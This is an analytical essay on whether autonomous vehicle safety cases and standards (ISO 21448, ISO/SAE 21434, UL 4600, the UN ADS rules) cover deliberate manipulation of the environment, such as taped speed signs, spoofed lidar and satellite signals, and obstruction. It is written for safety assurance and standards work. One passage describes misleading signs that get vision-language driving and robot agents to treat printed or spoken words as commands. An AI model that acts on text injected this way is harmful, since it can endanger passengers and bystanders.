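# What safety cases for autonomous vehicles assume about adversarial environments

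## Safety cases and deliberate manipulation of the environment

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the practice to British rules of the 1980s on major accident hazards, which required chemical sites to argue in writing that they had their dangers under control. Makers of autonomous vehicles now write safety cases too, and governments have begun to ask for them. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarised the drafts a month earlier. Those drafts require a manufacturer to show through claims, arguments and evidence that its system is at least as safe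 as a competent and careful human driver.

A safety case for a stated environment depends on assumptions about that environment, including the people in it. Safety engineers have long planned for pedestrians who step out without looking and drivers who run red lights. A person who alters a road sign so that a car will misread it poses a different problem, because that person is looking for situations the car handles badly.

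### The parts of a safety case

Imagine a company that wants to run driverless taxis in one town. Its safety case, cut down to the smallest useful size, might look like this:

- Top claim: the taxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in the town.
  - Supporting claim: the taxi keeps to the speed limit.
    - Evidence: tests in which the taxi's cameras read several thousand speed signs, some of them worn, dirty or half hidden by leaves; speed records from a year of driving with a safety driver on board.
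  - Supporting claim: the taxi stops in time for people and vehicles in its path.
    - Evidence: braking tests on a track; simulated runs in which pedestrians walk out from behind parked cars.
- Context: the town's public roads, with limits from 30 to 80 km/h, by day and night, except in snow or heavy rain. The signs show the limits that the town has set.

A safety case needs reasoning to connect the evidence to each claim. For the speed limit, the reasoning is roughly that cameras that read the test signs correctly will also read the town's signs correctly, and that the taxi drives no faster than the sign allows. Wagner and Carlan say such arguments are usually inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without proving it. They call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Real safety cases have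 the same parts as the taxi's, but far more of them. Engineers divide claims into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence, and often draw the result as a diagram.

Suppose somebody alters one sign with a strip of tape. The test results and the reasoning are as good as before, but the last line of the context is now false on one street, so the argument is no longer sound there.

Context lines therefore need as much care as claims. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to write out their assumptions about when, where and under what conditions a system will operate. Otherwise, they warn, it may meet scenarios that nobody considered during development and for which no assurance exists. They also show why these assumptions need detail. If a developer lists "doors" among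 the things an office robot will meet but doesn't specify their material, the list omits a possible hazard, because lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may fail to detect a translucent door. The word "signs" in the taxi's context is also too general, since it covers both the sign that the town put up and the same sign after someone has altered it with tape.

Hawkins and colleagues' pattern includes a separate claim that the system remains sufficiently safe outside its defined context, whether a human has taken over as planned or the system has left that context unintentionally. This claim would be hard to support for the taxi, which has no obvious way to detect that it has left the conditions in which its makers tested it.

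### Terms for automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as first published, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain. The driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not strategic choices such as the destination.

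The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed the system for: places, times of day, weather, and features that the road must have or must lack. In the taxi's safety case, the first sentence of the context describes the ODD. The Commission's definition is broad enough that a company could, in principle, add "signs free of tampering" to the list, but the taxi would then need a way to detect signs that had been tampered with.

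*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises the usual definition of a safety case for covering only "a given environment". The safety argument for an aircraft can rely on the pilot to decide not to fly into a storm, but a driverless car has nobody to make that decision. Koopman and Widen would drop the phrase from the definition and require acceptable safety in whatever environment the vehicle actually encounters, with the vehicle enforcing its own limits. They concede that enforcement is hard for machine learning, which has trouble recognising when a situation differs from its training data in a way that matters. An altered sign that looks ordinary to the camera would be especially hard to detect.

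A hazard is a potential source of harm. Koopman and Widen compare the definitions in the main standards, which differ in the cause they require. In ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, the cause is malfunctioning behaviour. In ISO 21448, which covers systems that can behave dangerously without any fault, it is hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. For the taxi, driving at 80 km/h on a 30 km/h street is a hazard, and it becomes a hazardous event when a child is crossing. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicle safety, broadens harm to "loss", which includes damage to property and the environment.

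When an automated vehicle cannot safely go on, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the term as used in SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The United Nations texts use the term "mitigated risk condition", and a draft amendment on the GlobalAutoRegs page *ADS* would change one table to match.

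A stopped vehicle can still do harm. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco counted at least 55 incidents of interference by robotaxis, and that the fire department's figure later rose to 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents had injured a person, but a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash can hold up a fire engine. An attacker who can make a car stop on cue can use this safety mechanism to cause such a delay deliberately.

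### Four kinds of manipulation

Environmental manipulation means deliberately changing what a system senses or encounters in the world without breaking into its software or networks. It takes four main forms.

People can alter the signs and markings that autonomous vehicles read, such as by repainting lane lines or putting stickers on stop signs. For example, someone could use black tape to turn the 3 on a 30 km/h sign near a school into an 8. An autonomous taxi could then encounter the sign with working cameras and unmodified software. A driver who knew the street would probably ignore the sign. The taxi might too, if it compares the camera reading with a stored map or the street's appearance, but otherwise it might speed up. The tape is cheap, requires no expertise, and stays in place until someone removes it. Every taxi in the fleet that passes the sign is therefore exposed to it, and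 they all run the same software.

An attacker can send false signals to a car's sensors without changing the road or doing anything that would look odd to a bystander. A roadside device can send laser pulses that a lidar unit registers as reflections from an obstacle, and a radio transmitter can imitate navigation satellites and shift the car's computed position.

The crudest kind of manipulation is direct physical interference, such as putting a traffic cone on the bonnet, covering a camera lens or surrounding the car. Much of this works without causing a perception error. If people stand in front of a driverless taxi, it detects them correctly and stays stopped, as it should, until they move.

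The last kind is written or spoken words that a system may take as an instruction. It matters for vehicles and robots whose AI models interpret images and language together. A car should obey a speed sign but not a placard or a shouted sentence, and the attack works by getting the model to treat such words as a command. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed misleading signs and tested them on AI agents for driving, emergency drone landing and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle. *Extended to Reality* (2026) addresses placement, since an attacker who puts text on a real object has to find the position and angle from which a camera will pick it up.

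All four differ from intrusion, in which an attacker gets into the software, the stored data or the messages between machines. A well-known example of intrusion is the 2015 Jeep attack, in which two researchers took control of a moving car through its mobile connection. Text attacks show the difference most clearly, because the same words can arrive by either route. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes two channels for malicious text. One is the robot's task instruction, which an attacker can change through, for example, a compromised task queue. The other is a printed notice on a counter or a label on an appliance, which the robot reads for itself. An operator can protect a task queue with passwords and access controls, but these don't stop people from putting up notices.

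An attacker could make a self-driving taxi reach 80 km/h outside a school by putting tape on the speed limit sign, or by breaking into the company's map server and changing the stored limit. Both attacks put a child on the crossing in the same danger, but different specialists would investigate them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that safety and security have often been separate disciplines, each with its own regulation, standards and culture. They call a safety case that ignores security incomplete and unconvincing.

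Bloomfield and colleagues also tried a remedy on a golf cart converted to drive itself. In a conventional hazard study, analysts consider what would happen at each connection in the system if, for example, no data arrived. The team added malicious acts to the possible causes. They logged both hardware failure and tampering with the lens as causes of losing the camera image. Either leads to the same hazard, an unnecessary emergency stop, perhaps in the middle of a junction. The countermeasures, which include a cross-check against the lidar and a diagnostic for image quality, also address both causes. This is encouraging, but someone who tampers with the camera might also interfere with the lidar, which a broken camera would never do.

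### The non-adversarial assumption

The non-adversarial assumption is the premise, stated or implied, that nobody arranges the environment to make the system fail. In the taxi's safety case, the sentence about signs implies it. The assumption is acceptable, because human drivers also rely on signs being genuine, and a company could never finish a safety case that had to address every conceivable saboteur. But readers need to be able to tell whether a safety case makes the assumption, and whether they can depends on the form it takes.

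The taxi company could state in the context of its safety case, "We assume that nobody has altered the signs." Anyone judging the case would then know what it leaves out and could ask whether that is tolerable in this town. Published standards rarely state such an assumption so plainly. ISO 34502, a guide to scenario-based evaluation of automated driving on limited-access highways, comes fairly close. Its scope, as reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, excludes safety issues involving misuse, the human-machine interface, or cybersecurity. These exclusions are explicit, but a reader still has to work out whether putting tape on a sign counts as misuse, cybersecurity or neither.

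Writers can also imply the assumption by not mentioning deliberate interference. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) sorts events by whether they are reasonably foreseeable and whether they are preventable, and evaluates only those that are both. For events that are foreseeable but not preventable, the association asks for measures to limit the harm. Events that are preventable but not foreseeable become lessons for later designs, and events that are neither are left to insurance and other social measures. The framework's description of its scope does not mention deliberate interference, and the taped sign could fit more than one of these groups. It is foreseeable that people will tamper with signs somewhere, but it is much less clear that a company can foresee this tape on this sign, and whether the evaluation covers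 the case depends on that judgement. Leaving tampering out of a safety case is weak evidence about what a company has done, since its engineers may have studied it and filed the results elsewhere, but the omission leaves an assessor with nothing to check.

The remaining form is to refer the matter to another document. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) does this in a table of possible causes of hazardous events, which assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. This division is sensible, provided that the second document covers everything the first excludes. The map server in the taxi example plainly belongs with the security engineers. The sign is harder to assign, because the tape is on public property and the attacker never touched the car. If the safety team refers the sign to the security team as an attack, and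 the security team sends it back because the sign is not part of the vehicle, neither will have analysed it.

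## Which standard covers a deliberately altered road

Two standards cover most of the safety engineering for a car's electronics. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error, while ISO 21448 covers dangerous behavior that occurs when nothing in the system is broken. When somebody puts tape on a speed sign, the taxi's camera, software and brakes all still work, so ISO 21448 seems to apply. But that standard excludes some cases, and whether the tape is one of them depends on how an engineer interprets a few short phrases.

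### Faults and insufficiencies

Engineers applying ISO 26262 rate a hypothetical malfunction, such as brakes that don't respond, on three scales, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Severity runs from no injuries to life-threatening ones, exposure from very low to high probability, and controllability from easy to practically impossible. The combined ratings give an integrity level from A to D, or the label QM (quality management) if the risk is too low to need one. For a malfunction that could kill and that nobody could control, the level rises from A at the lowest exposure to D at the highest. Many malfunctions of a driverless taxi would get the worst controllability rating because the passengers can't take over.

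This method has to start from a malfunction. According to *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make the car deviate from it. A taxi that reads 80 on an altered sign and drives at 80 has done what its designers intended, so it has not malfunctioned.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, if the designers never said what the car should do in some situation, or in performance, if a part can't do its job well enough. A 2021 draft of the standard gives the example of a system that can't handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. The published standard applies to driving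 automation from Level 1, where the system only assists a driver, to Level 5, where it can drive everywhere.

### How a triggering condition leads to harm

SOTIF engineers think of an accident as a chain. A system has an insufficiency, which may go unnoticed for years until a circumstance called a triggering condition sets off hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if somebody is in the way and nobody can avert the crash. Under the definitions in the 2021 draft, a weakness in the specification counts as an insufficiency only if it leads to hazardous behaviour in combination with at least one triggering condition.

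In the taxi's case, the insufficiency might be that the software accepts any legible speed sign without checking it against anything else. The triggering condition is a sign showing 80 on a 30 km/h street, and the hazardous behaviour is driving there at 80. The chain would be the same if a council worker had put up the wrong sign by mistake. It doesn't depend on motive, so engineers can use it to analyse deliberate acts just as well as accidental ones.

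ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list them as follows:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. A faded sign that the taxi reads correctly is in Area 1. If testers find that the camera misreads signs in low sun, that scenario is in Area 2 until the company changes the system or restricts where and when it drives. A taped sign that nobody at the company has thought of is in Area 3.

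"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, though the person who taped the sign may know the scenario well. More test driving will turn up more of the odd situations that arise by accident, but not necessarily one that someone created on purpose. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on monitoring after release, so the company can also learn of the taped sign from a report from the road. That report can move the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, where engineers can work on it.

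### What ISO 21448 leaves out

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while using a system that needs supervision. The 2021 draft distinguishes direct misuse, which can itself lead to hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which leaves the driver unable to control hazardous behaviour when it occurs. Direct misuse occurs, for example, when a driver wrongly believes that the automation is on.

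ISO's exclusions include "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. The draft's example of feature abuse is a substitute hand that fools a car into thinking the driver is holding the wheel. In the standard's first version, which ISO published in 2019 and later withdrew, feature abuse meant an intentional alteration to the system's operation. Both versions bring to mind an owner who defeats a safeguard in their own car. Somebody who tapes a sign isn't using the car, so "intended use" is an odd phrase to apply to them. But the 2022 wording doesn't specify whose deliberate actions it means, so a company could cite it to justify leaving sabotage out of its analysis.

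ISO also broadened the exclusion for security. The draft excluded only attacks "exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities". The published scope excludes "cybersecurity threats", although a table in the introduction keeps the older wording. In the draft, that table listed only "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The published version adds that the misuse may be by the user or by other road participants, which makes it clearer that people outside the car count.

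### Sorting the manipulations

Table 1, in the introduction to ISO 21448, matches causes of hazardous events to the standards that cover them. The version below adds a column of manipulations and leaves out two rows, one on confusing controls and displays and one on direct harm from a sensor, such as eye damage from a lidar beam.

| Cause of hazardous event | Standards that ISO assigns | Manipulations that could belong here |
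|---|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 | None of those below, since nothing in the car is broken |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms | ISO 21448 | Any manipulation that exposes a weakness in perception or planning |
| Foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 | Cone on the bonnet |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 | Changed limit on the map server; possibly false laser returns |
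| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448, ISO 20077, ISO 26262, IEC 61508 | False satellite navigation signals |
| Vehicle surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure, weather and electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448, ISO 26262, standards on electrical interference | Taped sign; possibly the cone and false laser returns |

The taped sign fits best in the last row, which covers the impact of passive infrastructure on the vehicle without specifying how the infrastructure came to look as it does. On this reading, ISO 21448 applies, and the tape is a triggering condition like dirt or leaves. The alternative is to call the tape an attack and the camera's susceptibility to it a vulnerability, which would make the problem one for security engineers. That stretches the word "vulnerability", since a camera that reads a convincing 80 as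 80 has read it correctly. The security classification is more plausible if the attacker has computed a pattern of stickers that looks meaningless to people and exploits a quirk of one particular image classifier.

False laser returns are harder to assign to a standard. The row on surroundings includes electromagnetic interference, and laser light is electromagnetic radiation. But the interference standards that ISO lists there, such as ISO 11452 and ISO 10605, concern radio-frequency fields and static discharges that upset electronics. A lidar is built to receive laser pulses, so registering forged ones is not interference in that sense. Security engineers would recognise the problem, because the sensor accepts signals whose source it cannot verify. The problem could also fall under SOTIF, since ISO lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour.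 It makes sense for both teams to analyse it, with the security team examining how somebody could produce the pulses and the safety team examining what the car does when they arrive.

Putting a cone on a car's bonnet doesn't exploit a security vulnerability. The person who does it is usually a pedestrian and so a road participant, and once people have done it to one company's cars, other companies can't easily call it unforeseeable. The act therefore falls under misuse. However, a note in the introduction says that foreseeable misuse "excludes intentional alterations made to the system's operation". The note probably refers to people who modify the system itself, but somebody who immobilises a car with a cone has also intentionally changed its operation.

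The 2021 draft lists ice on a sensor as an example of something that can lead to hazardous behaviour, and a passenger accidentally blocking a sensor's view by opening a door as an example of foreseeable misuse. If a bystander covers the same sensor with tape, the car loses the same view and has to respond in the same way. But an engineer who reads that note strictly could leave out the bystander while still covering the ice and the door.

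Which standard covers a wrong speed limit also depends on how it got into the company's map. ISO 21448 covers communication with a back office if it can affect the vehicle's decisions and create a hazard, so it applies when an employee types 80 instead of 30 by mistake. If an intruder makes the same change, ISO/SAE 21434 applies instead.

### UL 4600 and the duty to argue for an exclusion

UL 4600 is a standard for building and judging the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The scope of the current edition (UL, 2023) explicitly includes foreseeable misuse and abuse, physical attacks such as damage to a sensor, and risks from "accidental and malicious physical acts" by people including passengers, pedestrians, other road users and those who aren't on the road. It leaves out the details of information security, though it requires a security plan and raises some security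 topics that may be specific to autonomous vehicles.

Taping a sign is a malicious physical act, so it is in scope, as is the cone. The clearest basis for including false laser returns is another entry in the scope, on operation with "inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or misleading data provided by sensors". That entry applies whether the sensor was misled by a reflection from a wet road or by a person with a transmitter.

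UL also makes it unnecessary to decide whether a road sign is part of the vehicle. It calls what is being assessed an "item" rather than a system or product, because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes not normally considered part of a car. If the taxi relies on the town's signs to choose its speed, the signs belong in the safety case.

The standard lists prompt elements, which are topics that the author of a safety case has to consider. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes each clause as a requirement followed by relevant prompts, which UL grades from mandatory to recommended. The lists aren't exhaustive, and UL expects design teams to add topics that matter for their own vehicle. A company therefore can't justify leaving tape out of its safety case on the grounds that no prompt mentions it. The free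 voting draft, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), shows how the prompts work and differs only slightly from the first edition, but a safety case for a new vehicle should follow the current text.

UL accepts that companies will often consider a difficult topic and then exclude it from the ODD, rather than make the car operate normally in it, but they must then argue that the exclusion itself doesn't create unacceptable risk. In one of the examples, a company excludes snow, but snow sometimes falls without a forecast while cars are on the road. The company therefore argues in its safety case that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. It also argues, with evidence, that snow is rare enough there that the extra risk from these stops is acceptable.

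If the taxi company added "signs free of tampering" to its ODD, it would have to show, as in the snow example, that a taxi can end its trip safely when it meets a taped sign, and that taped signs are rare enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Both are harder to show than for snow. A car can usually detect snow, but a good forgery looks like an ordinary sign. Weather records also give a fair idea of how often it will snow next winter, but nobody keeps comparable records of taped signs, and one person could change their frequency in an evening.

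UL's other example is a more promising model. A company excludes unpaved roads without lane markings and argues that its maps and geofencing (software limits on where the car may go) keep the cars off them. It also has to argue that it can quickly identify roads that have temporarily lost their markings during repaving. The taxi company could make a similar argument about signs. Its cars pass the same school many times a day, so if a sign changes from 30 in the morning to 80 at noon, the software could keep the lower limit and alert someone to check the sign. The safety case could then rest on how quickly the company notices an alteration, which it can test by covering its own signs on a closed course.

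UL 4600 doesn't cover what level of risk society should accept, so the taxi company can't use it to decide how many taped signs are too many. Mobility Engineering Tech quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, as saying that nobody can pick up the standard and design a vehicle to it. Beuse thinks its use is to make a company assemble a structured safety argument.

### Security, AI and the behaviour of other road users

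ISO/SAE 21434 covers the management of cybersecurity risk in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. A camera is a component, so a security team can include attacks that arrive through the lens. The team would list what needs protecting, describe how somebody might attack it, and estimate how feasible each attack is. Manufacturers who sell in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155 already need a process of this kind. But the process starts from the vehicle's own electronics, so a team working from a diagram of the car's computers and connections could easily overlook road signs.

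ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that its guidance complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and applies when a safety-critical component includes an AI model, especially if the risk comes from the model's behaviour. It is therefore a natural source of guidance for a car whose model follows a placard. ISO 21448 also applies, since Table 1 lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms separately and assigns them to that standard. Engineers would use ISO 21448 to find the hazard and ISO/PAS 8800 to deal with the model that causes it.

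ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, describe it as extending from safety by design to monitoring after deployment, with cybersecurity included. Covering safety and security in one document should make it harder for each team to assume that the other has dealt with an altered sign. But they report that the document defines a safety case as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments, so a company still has to decide whether its environment includes people who deliberately alter the road, for example with tape.

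IEEE 2846 sets out what a model of safe driving should assume about the movements of other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. This kind of assumption protects against some hostile behaviour without mentioning it. If a driver brakes suddenly to provoke a crash, a taxi that has kept the right distance can stop in time, provided the other car brakes no harder than the model assumes. Physical limits on braking apply to malicious drivers as much as careless ones, but there is no comparable limit on what somebody can write on a sign.

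### Whether the standards leave a gap

The argument that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/SAE 21434 covers a deliberately altered road depends on the scope clause of ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats. Table 1 of ISO 21448 assigns only attacks on vehicle security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. Tape on a sign could count as a cybersecurity threat without exploiting a vehicle vulnerability, in which case neither standard would cover it. Table 1 also suggests the opposite, because it keeps the vehicle's surroundings within ISO 21448. But the table is in the introduction, which can't contain requirements under ISO's drafting rules, whereas the scope clause sets the limits of the standard. If the two conflict, the scope clause should prevail.

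Mudunuri and colleagues also find the two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving while it is engaged. They turn to UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 to close the gap, citing the probabilistic behaviour of AI and the difficulty of assuring safety within an ODD. This supports the general complaint that the older standards are not enough for driverless cars, but it is not evidence about sabotage.

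The usual reply is that these standards should be read together. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, describes it in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* as an umbrella framework that other standards fit into. He expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or its American military counterpart for part of the work, and UL 4600 to make sure that the parts add up to an acceptable whole. ISO likewise describes functional safety and SOTIF as complementary. The reply is a good one for a company that uses all these documents, because its UL 4600 safety case has to address malicious physical acts, whatever its safety and security teams decide about the tape.

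However, a company can follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 without using UL 4600. Even a complete set of standards helps only if the problems one team finds reach the next team. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a failed handover with no attacker involved. Engineers often assume that a component with the QM label under ISO 26262 can't cause a SOTIF hazard either, so they don't look for one. They test this assumption on a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. The hazard is that the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable and switches the feature on. Under ISO 26262, this hazard got the QM label because the driver remains responsible for the car. In the SOTIF analysis, they found possible severe injuries and only moderate controllability, so they had to assess the remaining risk. For the worked example,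 they assumed this risk was too high and added a requirement for diverse sensing to confirm that the car was where it should be.

Somebody who repainted the lane lines could cause the same wrong judgement, and the extra sensing would make that harder. The case concerns one feature at one company, so it can't show how often such handovers fail. But it shows that two complementary standards can give very different impressions of one hazard, and that a label from the first, such as "only QM", can discourage people from applying the second. Labelling a hazard "a security matter" could easily have the same effect.

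A company that relies on the ISO standards alone has a gap, which comes more from uncertainty about who is responsible than from a lack of methods. The company can close it by writing down, for each manipulation it can think of, which team will analyse it and under which document, and by having that team confirm that it accepts the job. For the taped sign, the entry might read "SOTIF team, as a triggering condition from passive infrastructure; security team to advise on how people could alter signs." Anyone judging the safety case should look for an entry like this. Without one, a statement that the taxi conforms to ISO 21448 is not evidence that the company analysed tampering, because it may have conformed by excluding tampering.

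### Adversarial examples in SOTIF work

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, review a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly so that a neural network gets them wrong. They note that people usually file this research under cybersecurity, but argue that it also belongs in SOTIF work because malicious traffic signs and adversarial obstacles are part of the environment in which a self-driving car operates. They also see adversarial examples as a useful source of tests. Some altered patterns fool a network on almost any image, and engineers could use them to stand in for bad weather or failing sensors.

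The second suggestion is easier to adopt. A company that uses such patterns to find weak spots in its camera software is looking for insufficiencies, which is what ISO 21448 is for, and it doesn't have to consider an attacker. The first suggestion would require ISO to narrow its exclusion, or a company to go beyond the standard voluntarily.

Yan and Yin also propose defences, including one called randomised smoothing that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The software adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the result can't change under any alteration smaller than

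R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. To measure the size of an alteration, one squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

For a greyscale image with brightness values from 0 to 1, R is about 0.64 when σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1. A strip of black tape that covers 100 pixels and darkens each by 0.8 is an alteration of size 8, more than twelve times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee is sound, but it is meant for changes too faint for people to notice, and tape is easy to see. Most of the research in the review also focuses on such faint changes. The review's table of classical attack methods concentrates on digital attacks and marks only two of its 50 entries as physical.

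When somebody turns the 3 on a speed limit sign into an 8, the sign shows 80, and even a perfectly robust classifier would read it as 80. Training the network to resist adversarial examples can help against stickers that make a camera, but not a person, mistake a stop sign for something else. If the altered sign would also fool a person new to the town, the taxi needs another source of information, such as a stored map, readings from earlier cars, or a rule that it never drives at 80 past a school.

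### The next edition of ISO 21448

ISO is revising the standard. DIN, the German standards body, gives 14 October 2025 as the start of the project, and on 3 July 2026 the second edition reached the stage at which ISO begins studying a working draft. The listed scope still excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, in the same words as before. That may mean little this early, since committees often keep the old scope until they agree on a new one. A revision of ISO 26262 was also at the working-draft stage in March 2026, under the same ISO subcommittee, so its members could set the boundaries of both standards together. To settle the case of the taped sign, they would only need to add a few words to the row on vehicle surroundings, stating whether "passive infrastructure" includes infrastructure that somebody has deliberately altered.

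## What regulators require about hostile acts

A company can choose which standards to follow, but it must obey the rules of every country where it sells or runs its cars. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), where governments agree common rules for vehicles, voted for two texts on automated driving with matching technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement, a template that each country decides whether and how to write into its own law. The other is a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement, and it binds the countries that apply it. As Inside Global Tech explains, these include the EU, Japan and South Korea, which approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it and recognise each other's approvals.

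Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, voted for the global technical regulation, now GTR No. 26. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, records abstentions by Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, is legally still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027, well after the "roughly one month" that UN News gave in June.

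### How the UN rules work

The UN texts contain few fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on a company's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail criteria.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, a manufacturer has to run a safety management system, a set of procedures that cover the car from development until after deployment, with periodic independent audits. It then writes a safety case to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The authority judges whether the evidence is suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Once the cars are on the road,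 the manufacturer monitors them, investigates and reports safety-relevant occurrences, and uses what it learns to revise its list of hazards. Each car also carries a recorder for safety data, which the manufacturer must protect against unauthorised access and manipulation.

Because there are so few fixed tests, an autonomous taxi's response to a taped sign will be examined only if the company includes it in its hazard analysis or an assessor asks about it. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators will audit the company's scenario analysis for coverage of "reasonably foreseeable conditions". Assessors therefore have grounds to ask about tampering if they think it is foreseeable, but no obvious duty to ask otherwise.

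The instructions for assessors in Regulation 185 also have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), in October 2026 the UK listed requirements that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The UK asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

### Cybersecurity, misuse and other road users

The UN rules cover intrusion. According to Inside Global Tech, the capabilities a system must have include cybersecurity and software updates. Britain drafted provisions on both in October 2025, and the UN's group on cybersecurity put a review of these requirements on its agenda for April 2026. If an intruder could change the speed limits on the taxi company's map server, the company would have to address that vulnerability.

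The rules on misuse are mostly about people inside the car. A manufacturer needs safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and Inside Global Tech gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. This prevents a passenger from grabbing the wheel, but it doesn't prevent a pedestrian from obstructing the car with a traffic cone.

The term "other road user" might cover the pedestrian, but the drafters have argued about it for a different reason. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the interests of animals and other sentient beings, proposed adding animals to the definition. Some delegates asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviours, and the group postponed the question.

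A related proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require the safety case to address two classes of other road users. The first is people who use the road intentionally and know the traffic rules. The second is sentient beings, such as children and animals, that can't be expected to respond predictably to signals or rules. Someone who blocks a taxi for fun fits neither class well. They know the rules, can predict quite accurately what the taxi will do, and use that knowledge to stop it. A company could design for a child who runs into the road without designing for an adult who stands there because the car will wait.

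Sidley, Inside Global Tech and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) all summarize the draft regulation, and none lists a requirement about people who deliberately alter the road or obstruct a car. This is only weak evidence that the regulation has no such requirement, since short summaries of a long legal text leave a lot out. But little in the summaries would stop a company from excluding tampering from its safety case, so any duty to address it would have to come from the general requirements.

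One of those general requirements, as Sidley quotes it, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The wording makes no exception for a system that somebody has deceived. Another is the comparison with a competent and careful human driver, which turns out to cover quite a lot of manipulation without mentioning it:

- A careful driver who saw "80" outside a school would doubt the sign. A taxi that accelerated would do worse than that driver, whoever was to blame for the tape.
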